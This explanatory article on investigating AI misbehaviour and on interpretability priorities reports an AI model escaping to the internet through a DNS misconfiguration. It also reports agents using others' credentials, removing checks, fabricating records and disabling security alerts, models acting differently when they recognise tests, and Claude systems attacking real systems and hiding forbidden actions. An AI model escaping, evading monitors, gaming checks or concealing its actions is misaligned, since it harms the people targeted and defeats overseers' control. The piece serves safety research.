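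The September incident is better evidence that people can respond in time because it happened live, and a person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes. The model had reached the internet through a mistake in the network's DNS settings, which control how computers look up web addresses. OpenAI doesn't use the activation probes in its frontier training runs, so this alert presumably came from text too. But this is only one case, and a monitor that misses half of all escapes would still have had an even chance of catching it.

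### When a test looks like a test

Incident investigators start from a known failure, while auditors have to find out whether a model would misbehave in situations that haven't come up yet. In a post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes three approaches: fixed tests for known problems, observation during training and real work, and auditor agents that search for situations where a model misbehaves. The auditor agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user.

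OpenAI explains all three approaches in terms of what models do and write, which can leave the motive unclear. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts. OpenAI says the agent took the instruction to cover the alerts too, but an agent trying to avoid detection might have done the same thing.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect recognising a test to make them behave better in it. It is therefore hard to guess from behaviour alone whether a test makes a model look better or worse than it is in real use.

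In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic used readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals to study how the model's apparent suspicion of being tested affected its behavior. When Anthropic suppressed that suspicion, the model's rate of misaligned actions rose from zero in 100 scenarios to as much as 8 or 9%.

Chance alone would not explain a gap that large, since a model that misbehaves 8% of the time has only about a 0.02% chance of completing 100 scenarios without misbehaving. Most settings gave lower rates, however.

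Henry reports that Anthropic did not conclude that Sonnet 4.5 had been scheming. Even in the worst setting, it misbehaved no more often than the previous model, which did so in about 11% of cases. Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles.

The experiment doesn't settle whether Anthropic's explanation is right. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching would produce the same figures. The directions the researchers suppressed might also represent something like caution. Researchers could learn more by suppressing the suspicion again and adding a plain reminder of the model's principles to the prompt. If the misaligned actions stopped, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

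The internal evidence showed that the model scored zero partly because it suspected a test. Nobody could have established that from the 100 clean transcripts, although the researchers got the idea from the model's remarks about tests.

### Anthropic's own incidents

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating such behaviour. Lindsey cites the company's assessments of its recent cybersecurity incidents and of another incident during cyber testing by AISI. He says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led to the decision.

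Anthropic's public explanation of the hacking incidents has been disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from the newsletter thezvi, relays complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back.

The two explanations differ partly in what the model believed. Suppose a badly configured test lets a model reach a real company. The configuration explains most of what follows if the model believes the company is part of the exercise. But if the model recognises that the company is real and carries on, the configuration explains only how it reached the company.

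An investigator might look for such a belief using directions like those from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. She could recompute the activations from just before the attack and check whether they are closer to those for fictional scenarios or real ones. If the method is right 90% of the time and she started with even odds, a reading of "fictional" would raise the probability of that belief to 90%. But a method that works on single sentences may do much worse after hours of tool output. If it were right only 60% of the time in that setting, the same reading would raise the probability only to 60%.

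Even a reliable reading of the model's belief wouldn't establish its motive, because the model might believe the company is fictional but also be willing to attack a real one. To test that, the investigator would have to change the belief inside the model and rerun the step, preferably without targeting a real company.

### New priorities at two laboratories

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they would instead work directly on problems that matter for safety and measure their progress with experiments. In a talk the following day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda began his list of influential case studies with Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5.

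The team wrote, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. The Hugging Face incident had all of these. Explaining why a model chose one word in a short prompt may involve a few hundred neurons, but an agent's decision to join an attack may depend on a message it read a million tokens earlier and on everything it has written since.

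A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar change. It had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now favours research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to detect misaligned behaviour that a model never puts into words. According to Lindsey, one reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read text may catch less.
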